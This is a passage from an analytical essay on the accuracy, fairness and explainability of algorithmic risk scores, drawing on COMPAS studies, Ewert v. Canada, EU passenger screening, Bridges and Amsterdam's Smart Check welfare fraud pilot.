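This is the formula for precision from the benefits fraud example, rearranged, with 1 − m as the share of true cases caught.

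Suppose a score misses 35% of cases in each of two groups and has a precision of 60% in both, so there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Will reoffend | 1,500 (50%) | 1,200 (40%) |
| Correctly flagged | 975 | 780 |
| Wrongly flagged | 650 | 520 |
| Won't reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

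The false positive rates differ even though flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. The system could flag fewer people in Group A to lower that group's false positive rate to 29%, but if precision stayed at 60%, it would then miss 57% of the group's reoffenders. All three measures can be equal only if the groups have the same base rate or the score never flags anyone wrongly. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated scores around the same time.

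In Broward County, COMPAS also missed a larger share of cases among white defendants, which widened the gap in false positive rates. If its precision and share of missed cases had matched its overall figures for both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, instead of 45% and 23%. By this calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap.

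So calling COMPAS "reliable" doesn't specify which errors matter most. A judge who sees a high score cares about its precision, a defendant who would not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, and a future victim cares about missed cases. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed case is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as serious as a false alarm, which suggests how much people disagree.

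She also shows what the difference could mean using a hypothetical court that gives everyone above the cutoff six years and everyone else two. Among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would on average serve 4 years × (45% − 23%), or a little over ten months, longer than white defendants. No court uses such a crude rule, but the example shows why equal precision wouldn't satisfy these Black defendants.

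These figures all count arrests, not crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the base rate of 51% partly reflects policing, and so do some of the "correct" predictions. Equal precision would then be weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. It's hard to say how much weaker, because nobody has a record of the crimes that didn't lead to an arrest. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies this problem using felony cases from a large US county, but it had to simulate the true offences.

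### COMPAS against people

COMPAS might still be useful at 65% accuracy if judges are less accurate. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with ordinary people. They took 1,000 of the Broward defendants and recruited 400 people online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their age, sex, current charge and criminal history, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

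Individual participants were right about 62% of the time. When the researchers pooled the answers, accuracy rose to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same defendants, but the difference between the pooled answers and COMPAS was not statistically significant. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* puts the false positive rate at close to 40% for Black defendants and below 30% for white ones, for both the participants and COMPAS. Dressel and Farid then built a model that used only age and the number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

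Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argued in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the test favoured the humans. Participants saw only facts known to predict reoffending, while judges have to deal with a lot of irrelevant and emotive detail. Participants also got instant feedback, which judges almost never get. Individually, they did slightly but statistically significantly worse than COMPAS, and courts don't usually take the majority view of 20 people.

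Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new participants. Under the original conditions they got a similar result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. But the gap was wider for violent crime, for which only 11% of the defendants were arrested again. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83%, and people without it 60%. Participants kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate.

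Predicting that nobody would be violent would score 89% too, so Lin and colleagues also compared how well people and software ranked defendants by risk. They used data from another tool, the LSI-R, and gave participants ten extra facts on topics such as work and drug use. In one dataset, the half of defendants whom people thought riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The half that the LSI-R ranked riskiest included 74%, and the half ranked riskiest by the researchers' own statistical model included 80%.

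Dressel and Farid were therefore right that COMPAS adds little to a few obvious facts, but it doesn't follow that a judge would do as well without a tool. The participants weren't judges, and real judges might do better or worse.

### The people nobody released

Comparing software with real judges is harder because outcomes are missing for defendants the judges detained, as they are for applicants a lender refused. A model trained on released defendants could be badly wrong about those who were detained. For example, a judge might release only the young men who come to court with a supportive family. If the file doesn't mention families, the model will underestimate the risk young men pose.

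Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial solution in New York City's bail records. Defendants were assigned to judges largely by who was on duty, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. The researchers could let an algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. They could then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, because everyone in both groups had been released and their behaviour afterwards was on record.

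The algorithm did better than the strict judges. Their results would have been similar to the algorithm's if they had detained the next-riskiest people, but they detained people from across the range of predicted risk. Judges also released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions outperformed the judges, which suggests that their departures from their usual practice were mostly noise.

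In a wider simulation, the algorithm could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. The researchers found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. The simulation's results are less certain than those of the comparison between judges, because the simulation included releasing some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done.

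The study is strong evidence that human judgement is a poor benchmark in bail cases. It isn't evidence for COMPAS, since the researchers used their own algorithm. It also doesn't show that judges had the wrong aims, because some may have cared about things the algorithm didn't predict, such as whether a defendant would lose her job.

Human judges' decisions also show racial disparities. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses the near-random assignment of New York judges to estimate the average risk in each racial group, including the people whom judges had detained. It attributes about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions, rather than to differences in risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used a similar method to build algorithms that corrected for the missing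 outcomes of detained defendants. This correction removed the discrimination they had measured and made the predictions more accurate.

Better predictions also don't help defendants unless judges use them well. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky's introduction of a published risk score for bail. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. But judges in different counties applied the score differently, and across the state releases rose more for white defendants.

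### A rule that fits on a card

Rudin draws a bolder conclusion from results like Dressel and Farid's. If a short rule predicts as well as COMPAS, courts don't have to choose between reasons and accuracy. She gives an example that an algorithm called CORELS found in the Broward data:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
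- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the rule's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. She thinks that making a model readable often doesn't reduce its accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and convictions. COMPAS may not be a complicated model. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it, so the company probably keeps it secret for business reasons.

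A short rule also reduces the chance of clerical errors. If staff have a 1% chance of getting each answer wrong, a file with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3% for a file with three answers. With a short rule, if a 22-year-old's file lists two offences when one belongs to somebody else, she can see at once that the mistake changed the prediction.

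Wang and colleagues, who include Rudin, tested the idea more thoroughly on data from Florida and Kentucky. They tried to predict six types of crime, each within six months and within two years. Readable models did about as well as opaque ones on all 12 tasks, and generally better than COMPAS or the Kentucky score. But models built in one state tended to do worse in the other, so a readable rule needs local validation just as much as COMPAS did in Wisconsin.

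Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make sellers of opaque models report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This version seems hard to object to, since sellers ought to have that evidence anyway.

One objection to the stronger proposal is that companies might not develop models they can't keep secret. Rudin admits that a ban could discourage useful products if it applied too widely, and she suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing their models. Defendants might also game a published rule, although they can't change their age or erase a conviction. Readable models can take more skill and computing time to build, but that extra effort is small compared with the harm of a wrong prison sentence.

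Holsinger and colleagues also point out that probation officers want to know which problems to help people with, as well as who is likely to reoffend. Drug use and unemployment can change, but a rule based on age and past offences doesn't measure them. This is a good reason to keep a separate assessment of people's needs, which COMPAS also provides and Loomis didn't challenge, but not a good reason to keep the risk formula secret.

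I think the more serious limitation is that a readable rule can still be unfair. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a model that used only age showed a similar racial gap in false positives and missed cases. A 19-year-old man can see exactly why the CORELS rule flagged him, but he can't change the result until he is older. He might reasonably ask why he should be detained for being young and male. With the CORELS rule, a judge at least has to confront that question, whereas the parties in Loomis couldn't even establish how COMPAS took gender into account.

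Rudin's argument also applies more narrowly than her title suggests. Simple rules may match COMPAS partly because nobody can predict reoffending very well from these files. They might not match the best opaque model for reading X-rays, and she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in image recognition. But the evidence supports her for the sort of data that courts hold, and a court that wants to use a secret formula should have to show what benefit the secrecy brings.

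### Courts and legislatures since Loomis

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017. The same month, the Kansas Court of Appeals ruled in *State v. Walls* that a man on probation was entitled to see the complete LSI-R assessment used to set his supervision conditions, which was more disclosure than Loomis had received. Iowa's Supreme Court left the due process question undecided in two 2018 cases because the defendants hadn't raised it at sentencing.

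Legislatures have gone further. A 2019 Idaho law lets the public inspect the data and records used to build or validate pretrial risk tools, and it stops developers from using trade secrecy to keep them from a defendant. It wouldn't have helped someone in Loomis's position, because his score came up at sentencing. A California law passed the same year requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the results. California legislators had also voted in 2018 to replace cash bail with risk assessments, but voters rejected that plan in 2020.

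The federal First Step Act of 2018 comes closest to requiring both reasons and evidence of accuracy. It required the Justice Department to create a risk tool for federal prisoners, now called PATTERN, and to review and validate it every year. PATTERN scores affect how early prisoners can leave prison. The tool is a published table of points, so prisoners can check their own totals, much as Germans can with the new SCHUFA score. The department's reviews have found that PATTERN overpredicts general reoffending for some groups, including Black prisoners, which no prisoner could have discovered from their own score.

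## Courts that asked for proof of accuracy

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS scores with a warning attached, although it knew that nobody had validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin. Two years later, the Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar gap in the evidence and ruled that the prison service had broken the law. Jeffrey Ewert, the prisoner who brought the case, complained that nobody had shown the prison service's tests worked for people like him, and did not ask for an explanation of his scores.

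### Ewert v. Canada

Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five tools used by the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons. One was a checklist for psychopathy, which staff also used to predict reoffending. The other four estimated the risk of violent or sexual offences. Staff took results from some of these tools into account when they set his security level, refused him escorted trips outside prison and considered whether to recommend parole.

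The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) sets out the evidence. The developers had built and tested the tools mostly on people who weren't Indigenous. Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools therefore probably worked at least somewhat differently for Indigenous prisoners. He couldn't say how differently, or whether the effect was small enough to tolerate. The government's expert thought the tools were valid for everyone, but the trial judge gave her evidence little weight.

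By statute, the prison service must "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this was a duty to keep good records, and that a risk score can't be accurate or inaccurate because it only predicts more or less well. The majority replied that, in that case, the service must take steps to rely on scores that predict well. The government had defended the tools as objective and scientific, which the majority thought made checking them more important.

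Two of the nine judges agreed with the government that Ewert was entitled only to a correct file, with accurate facts such as his age, criminal record and completed courses. The majority held that the service must also take reasonable steps to find out whether predictions based on those facts are sound.

The lower appeal court had required Ewert to prove that the tools gave false results for Indigenous people, or probably did. The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test, because the question under the statute was whether the service had taken reasonable steps, not whether the scores were wrong. A prisoner may still need to show some reason for doubt, but Ewert had ample reason. The service had known of the concern since 2000. It had investigated other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, so it knew how to do such research. It had also told Ewert it would get an independent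 opinion on these tools, but never did.

The majority also relied on a provision that requires the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. It took this to mean that treating all prisoners identically isn't enough if doing so produces unequal results.

It seems right that the service, rather than the prisoner, should have to test the tool. Suppose a tool puts the risk of reoffending at 30% for a group of Indigenous prisoners, and the true figure is 20%. If the service followed up 100 of them and 20 reoffended, the 95% range would be about 13% to 29%, which is just enough to show that the tool overstates the risk. The service has thousands of files, but Ewert had only his own, and even a full explanation of how the tool reached his score would not have told him what happened to other people with the same score.

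### Why the constitutional claims failed

Ewert also lost every claim that the service had violated his rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. To show that the service had restricted his liberty arbitrarily, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk. Hart's evidence didn't prove this, since a tool that works less well for a group may still be better than guessing. The teachers in Houston lost their argument about the quality of their scores for much the same reason.

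His equality claim needed proof that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, or that such an error led to harsher treatment. The evidence established only that the tools might be less accurate for these prisoners. The tools could also have underestimated the risk, which the Court pointed out would endanger the public.

The missing research counted against the service under the statute but against Ewert under the Charter. The Charter result is awkward because the service was the one that hadn't done the research. It is defensible, since a court shouldn't find discrimination just because discrimination is possible. But it means that an institution that suspects a problem is safer from a constitutional claim if it doesn't investigate. Courts could reduce this advantage by presuming harm once a claimant raises a credible doubt, and letting the institution rebut the presumption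 with data. The German judges did something similar when they presumed that a SCHUFA score had been decisive.

### What the prison service did next

The Court declared that the service had breached its duty. It said that to keep using the tools, the service must at least research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the findings, the service might have to change how it used the scores or stop using them. The declaration didn't overturn any decision about Ewert, who had first complained in April 2000 and would have to challenge each decision separately. The trial judge had temporarily barred the service from using the scores against him, and the Supreme Court didn't restore that order.

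Six years after the judgment, the service still hadn't publicly responded to it, according to the *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) of the Office of the Correctional Investigator, Canada's prison watchdog. The office found no validated tool designed for or by Indigenous people and no timetable for producing one. A partnership with the University of Regina had led to a proposal but no concrete plans to carry it out.

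The service did commission a review by independent academics, who examined 91 studies of 22 risk tools. Most of the tools met at least a minimum statistical standard, but most also predicted less well for Indigenous people. Two tools that the service had developed were among the least accurate for Indigenous people. Fixed facts about a prisoner's past, such as age on first entering federal prison, were the weakest kind of evidence. A tool built on such facts also offers little recourse, because prisoners can't change them.

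Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* describes a more specific response to the ruling, a study that tested two tools on men convicted of sexual crimes and followed them for ten years. One of the tools, the Static-99R, is a revised version of one that Ewert had challenged. An AUC of 0.5 would mean a tool ranked the men by risk no better than chance. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes one man in five reoffended.

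| Tool | Group | Men | AUC | Approximate 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static-99R | Indigenous | 375 | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| Static-99R | White | 848 | 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| Static-2002R | Indigenous | 101 | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.75 |
| Static-2002R | White | 416 | 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.79 |

The researchers concluded that the evidence now justified using the Static-99R on Indigenous men, partly because its predicted reoffending rates matched the actual ones. The gap between the AUCs of 0.66 and 0.72 could be due to chance, though the tool could also be somewhat less accurate for Indigenous men. The researchers did not support using the Static-2002R, which overestimated Indigenous men's reoffending. That test included only 101 Indigenous men, so the tool's true AUC for them could be anywhere from no better than chance to higher than the figure for white men, and the researchers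 acknowledged that more data might change their conclusion.

A duty to validate ought to produce checks like this one, even though Ewert presumably didn't want this result. He was entitled to a check of the five tools he challenged, and the check of one tool's successor came out mostly in the service's favour.

The Custody Rating Scale affects more prisoners than any other tool because it helps decide everyone's first security level, but it wasn't among the five tools Ewert challenged. In 2022 Canada's Auditor General found that the Correctional Service hadn't validated the scale since 2012 and had never validated it for Black prisoners (Government of Canada, *Report 4—Systemic Barriers—Correctional Service Canada*). The service then published its own *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023), and in its *Response to the 50th Annual Report of the Correctional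 Investigator* it maintained that new research showed its tools were valid for initial classification. The Correctional Investigator objected in 2024 that no independent experts had done such research on the scale. These claims could both be true, since the service has tested the scale but no one outside it has.

Indigenous women are now seeking the remedy that Ewert didn't get, through a proposed class action that asks for damages and an order to stop using the scale on them. They argue that the effects of colonisation make Indigenous people score badly on "street stability", a part of the scale that covers work, education, family relationships and housing. The Federal Court refused to let the case proceed as a class action. In *Michel v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025), the Federal Court of Appeal upheld that refusal but allowed the lead claimant, Aileen Michel, to rewrite her equality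 claim and apply again. The court did not decide whether the scale was biased.

Prison wardens make the final decision on security levels, and they sometimes placed Michel at a lower level than her score suggested. But the judges said that a discrimination claim about a group could succeed even if the tool didn't harm every member. This matters a lot for claims based on statistics, which can show that a tool inflates scores on average but can rarely show that it inflated a particular person's score. Michel's lawyer, who also represented Ewert, estimates that the class has about 1,000 members (Schofield, 2025, *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive*).

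### Screening air passengers

Ewert could win without any argument about opacity, but in a case about air travel the CJEU needed both standards, explanation and proven reliability. An EU directive of 2016 requires airlines to send police units the details passengers give when they book. Software compares these with databases of wanted people and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian version of these rules, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether the directive was valid.

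The Court of Justice of the European Union noted in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) that at least five in six of the people the system flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on human review to be false matches, so its precision was at most 17%. The false positive rate could still be low, as in the benefits fraud example. If the system flagged 600 of 100,000 passengers and 500 of those 600 were innocent, the rate would be about 0.5%. The five-in-six figure depends on the reviewers' judgment, since a match counted as false when they rejected it, and it leaves out any criminals the system missed.

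The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It accepted that so many errors limited the system's usefulness, and held that its suitability depended mainly on the human review working properly. The directive already required staff to review every match individually, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains. The Court added that reviewers need clear and objective criteria, and that authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. The software's own criteria must be reliable, specific and non-discriminatory, and must take account of facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt. Authorities must review them regularly.

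The Court also excluded self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weights of those criteria, without human intervention. One reason was that the directive calls for criteria set in advance. The other was that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, human review may become pointless and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

In this judgment, the software's poor accuracy is part of the argument for giving reasons. Most flags are wrong, so someone has to review them, and she can do that much better if she knows what caused each one. If the software flags a woman because her name resembles a wanted man's, a reviewer who knows this can clear her in a minute. A reviewer who sees only a risk score of 0.83 has to investigate from scratch or trust the score.

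A defender of track records could object that a self-learning system might flag far fewer innocent people. It might, for example, find the same 100 criminals but flag only 100 innocent passengers instead of 500. But the police could still receive more innocent people's names if reviewers can't tell what triggered the flags. If reviewers clear 490 of the original 500 but only half of the opaque system's 100, the police receive the names of 10 innocent people from the first system and 50 from the second. The Court had no such figures for either kind of system, so it couldn't know which would harm fewer people.

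The Court's point about remedies applies however accurate the system is, because even a very precise one will flag some innocent passengers, who will need grounds they can contest. The Court held that a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue, although the authorities don't necessarily have to show her the criteria at that stage. If she does sue, the judge must be able to examine them, and so must she unless this would threaten state security. None of this depended on whether a decision was solely automated, whereas the disputes over Article 22 of the GDPR did.

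It is less clear how much machine learning the ruling excludes. EU Reporter described it as a ban on self-learning systems. In the press release *Court ruling on passenger data*, Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, took it to exclude any black-box machine learning that assigns risk values. EU Reporter's narrower reading fits the Court's definition better, because a model that learned from past data and then stayed fixed would not rewrite its own criteria. But such a model can be just as opaque, and the Court's reasons about review and remedies would apply to it equally.

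### Checking the vendor's word

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales applied a duty much like the one in Ewert to face recognition. Police cameras in Cardiff had compared the faces of passers-by, including the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges, with a watchlist. British public bodies must consider how their policies affect equality between groups. The court ruled that the police had breached this duty because they had never checked, either themselves or through an independent tester, whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer said it had trained the software on a good mix of faces, but it kept the details confidential. The court found no clear evidence of bias, but the duty required the police to check for it. The police also could not rely on the fact that an officer looked at every match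 before anyone acted on it.

### A proposed rule for American trials

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert in a US federal court must show that the expert's opinion will probably help the court, rests on enough data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Proposed Rule 707 would impose the same conditions on machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, to stop parties from avoiding scrutiny by submitting a program's output on its own. The draft, which Law360 reproduces, exempts "basic scientific instruments".

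The proposal is stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) mentions two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In June 2026 the committee above it declined to recommend the rule and sent it back for further study, according to a timeline from the law firm Proskauer. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the rule-makers planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026, and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. The Justice Department also thinks Rule 702 already covers such evidence, according to Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026). Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) raises nearly the opposite objection, that software needs its own standards rather than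 a vocabulary designed for human experts.

The objection that Rule 707 is redundant is only partly convincing, because Rule 702 covers witnesses, and a printout isn't a witness. Even if Rule 707 were adopted, it would do little for most people subject to algorithmic decisions. Lenders and benefits offices don't follow the rules of evidence when they make decisions, and federal judges mostly don't have to follow them at sentencing, so someone in Loomis's position couldn't have used Rule 707 to keep out his score.

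### Who holds the data, and who gets relief

Proof of accuracy helps even people who could never interpret a model. Indigenous people make up about a third of Canada's federal prisoners. If the prison service finds that a tool exaggerates their risk and stops using it, they all benefit, including those who can't read the assessment or have never heard of it. An explanation helps only the people who receive it and can use it. But someone still has to force the institution to test the tool, which in this case took one prisoner 18 years, several lawyers and an expert witness.

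The test also requires stored data. In Bridges, the police had compared false matches by race and sex, but the system deleted most faces almost immediately, so nobody knew how many women or Black people had walked past the cameras. Without those totals, the police couldn't calculate a false positive rate for each group. Deleting the faces sensibly protected privacy, but it meant that any proper test had to use other faces, such as those of volunteers.

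Even with good data, a version of the reference class problem remains. Hart testified that people belong to a culture to different degrees, so a result for "Indigenous men" is an average over people who may differ a lot. It is even less informative about Indigenous women. A court that orders an institution to validate its tools also has to decide which groups the validation must cover.

The greatest weakness is what happens when an institution fails. Bridges won a declaration, as Ewert did, and neither declaration reversed a decision about anyone. Idaho's care recipients did much better, because the judge there froze the cuts. The trial judge in Ewert's case wanted to go in that direction by banning the tools until the service had tested them. The difficulty is that staff would then have to rely on their own judgement, which could easily be less accurate and just as biased. The academics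 who reviewed the 22 tools put the dilemma in their title, *Too risky to use, or too risky not to?*

A court or legislature could let an untested score lower a prisoner's security level but not raise it. Canadian law has had a similar one-way rule since 2019. Staff assessing an Indigenous prisoner's risk may consider the history of discrimination against Indigenous people, and its effects on the prisoner, only if this could lower the estimate. A one-way rule for scores would protect prisoners from unproven tools without waiting for the research. It would also lead to some underestimates of risk, and the public would bear that risk until someone tested the scores.

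## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, for accuracy and bias before relying on it, without a court ordering it to. The city also chose a type of model that people could read, and gave journalists the code and the results. Its attempt to offer both reasons and evidence of accuracy came closer than any other institution's so far, but the city abandoned the project after about three months of live use.

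Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating two Dutch failures. The first, SyRI, was a national system that could link 17 categories of government data to find possible benefit and tax fraud, and the authorities didn't have to tell people that it had flagged them. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state kept the risk model secret and said its inspectors had validated it, but the court could check neither the model nor the validation. The second was Rotterdam's model, which ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients on 315 inputs, including their age, their fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. WIRED reports that the city then paused the model after auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them. The investigative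 newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the model, tested it on invented profiles and found it more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a person with the opposite characteristics. Lighthouse Reports also says the city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. Random checks found irregularities in about 21% of cases, which implies a rate of about 32% among the people the model selected.

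### A model people could read

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to investigators if it looks doubtful. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser quoted in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's republication of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

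The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

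Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine". This type of model learns a separate curve for each factor, which shows how much each value raises or lowers the score. (It can also include pairs of factors, which people can inspect in the same way.) The model adds up these contributions and converts the total, s, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s). Smart Check used 15 factors and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The contributions here are invented:

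| Factor | What the file shows | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | | −0.40 |
| Earlier benefits | Yes | +0.35 |
| Assets | €4,000 | +0.20 |
| Addresses on file | 3 | +0.25 |
| The other 12 factors together | | −0.10 |
| Total | | +0.30 |

This applicant's score is 0.57, so the model flags her. Suppose two of the addresses recorded for her belong to somebody else, and that a single address would contribute −0.05 to her total. Her total would then be 0 and her score 0.50, which is below the threshold. As with SCHUFA's new score, anyone with the table could find the error without a post-hoc explanation.

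The city left gender, nationality and age out of the model, along with postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model's designers knew that the remaining factors might still correlate with these characteristics.

### The people it would screen

The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member panel of benefit recipients, advocates and others, opposed it. The panel's criticism over three meetings, beginning in autumn 2021, led the city to use fewer factors in the model and remove age as one of them. In March 2022 the panel asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

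openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel*, the city's account of its consultations, credits the council with valuable input but doesn't mention that it wanted the project stopped. The council could improve the model but had no power to refuse it. City councillors had little more say, since they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

### Correcting the first version

In 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

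| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city judged fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, compared with about 70% by the false positive rate. The city's measure makes the gap look smaller because it divides wrongful flags by everyone in the group, including people who did need investigating. By precision, Dutch applicants fared worse. As with COMPAS, no adjustment could equalise all these measures.

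The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the data contain 600 Western applicants, of whom 240 (40%) needed investigating, and 400 non-Western applicants, of whom 240 (60%) did. The overall rate is 48%. One standard formula gives the cases that needed investigating a weight of 1.2 if the applicant was Western and 0.8 if non-Western. The cases that didn't get weights of about 0.87 and 1.3, respectively. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 48%, so factors that merely separate one group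 from the other are less useful to the model.

This nearly eliminated the gap the city was trying to close, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city hadn't checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results by nationality could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

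In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city stated that Smart Check was better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating, and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry now lists the model as out of use, but still contained both claims when the city last edited it in September 2025.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. According to the register, a member of the enforcement staff did a further check before any full investigation. A human made the final decision.

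The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also reversed:

| | Whom it was more likely to wrongly flag |
| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First version, in tests | Men, non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted version, in the pilot | Women, Dutch nationals |

Lighthouse Reports' own analysis found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, too.

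The comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it sounds. According to the article the Pulitzer Center republished, a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare them directly. If Lighthouse is right, the comparison relies on caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

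The pilot was also small, so the finding that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged could be due to chance. Suppose it included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the women and 80 of the men. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. With four times as many applicants, the same relative gap would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

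This gives some support to Paul de Koning, the pilot's manager, who wanted about 12 more months of testing. He conceded that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. Another year of testing would also have meant investigating more people partly to learn whether the model was unfair to them. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told councillors he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

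### Why reading the model wasn't enough

Because the model is readable, people can see how it calculates a score, but what the score means depends on who is being scored. Smart Check was trained on 3,400 previously investigated cases, more than half of which had turned out to be worth investigating. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

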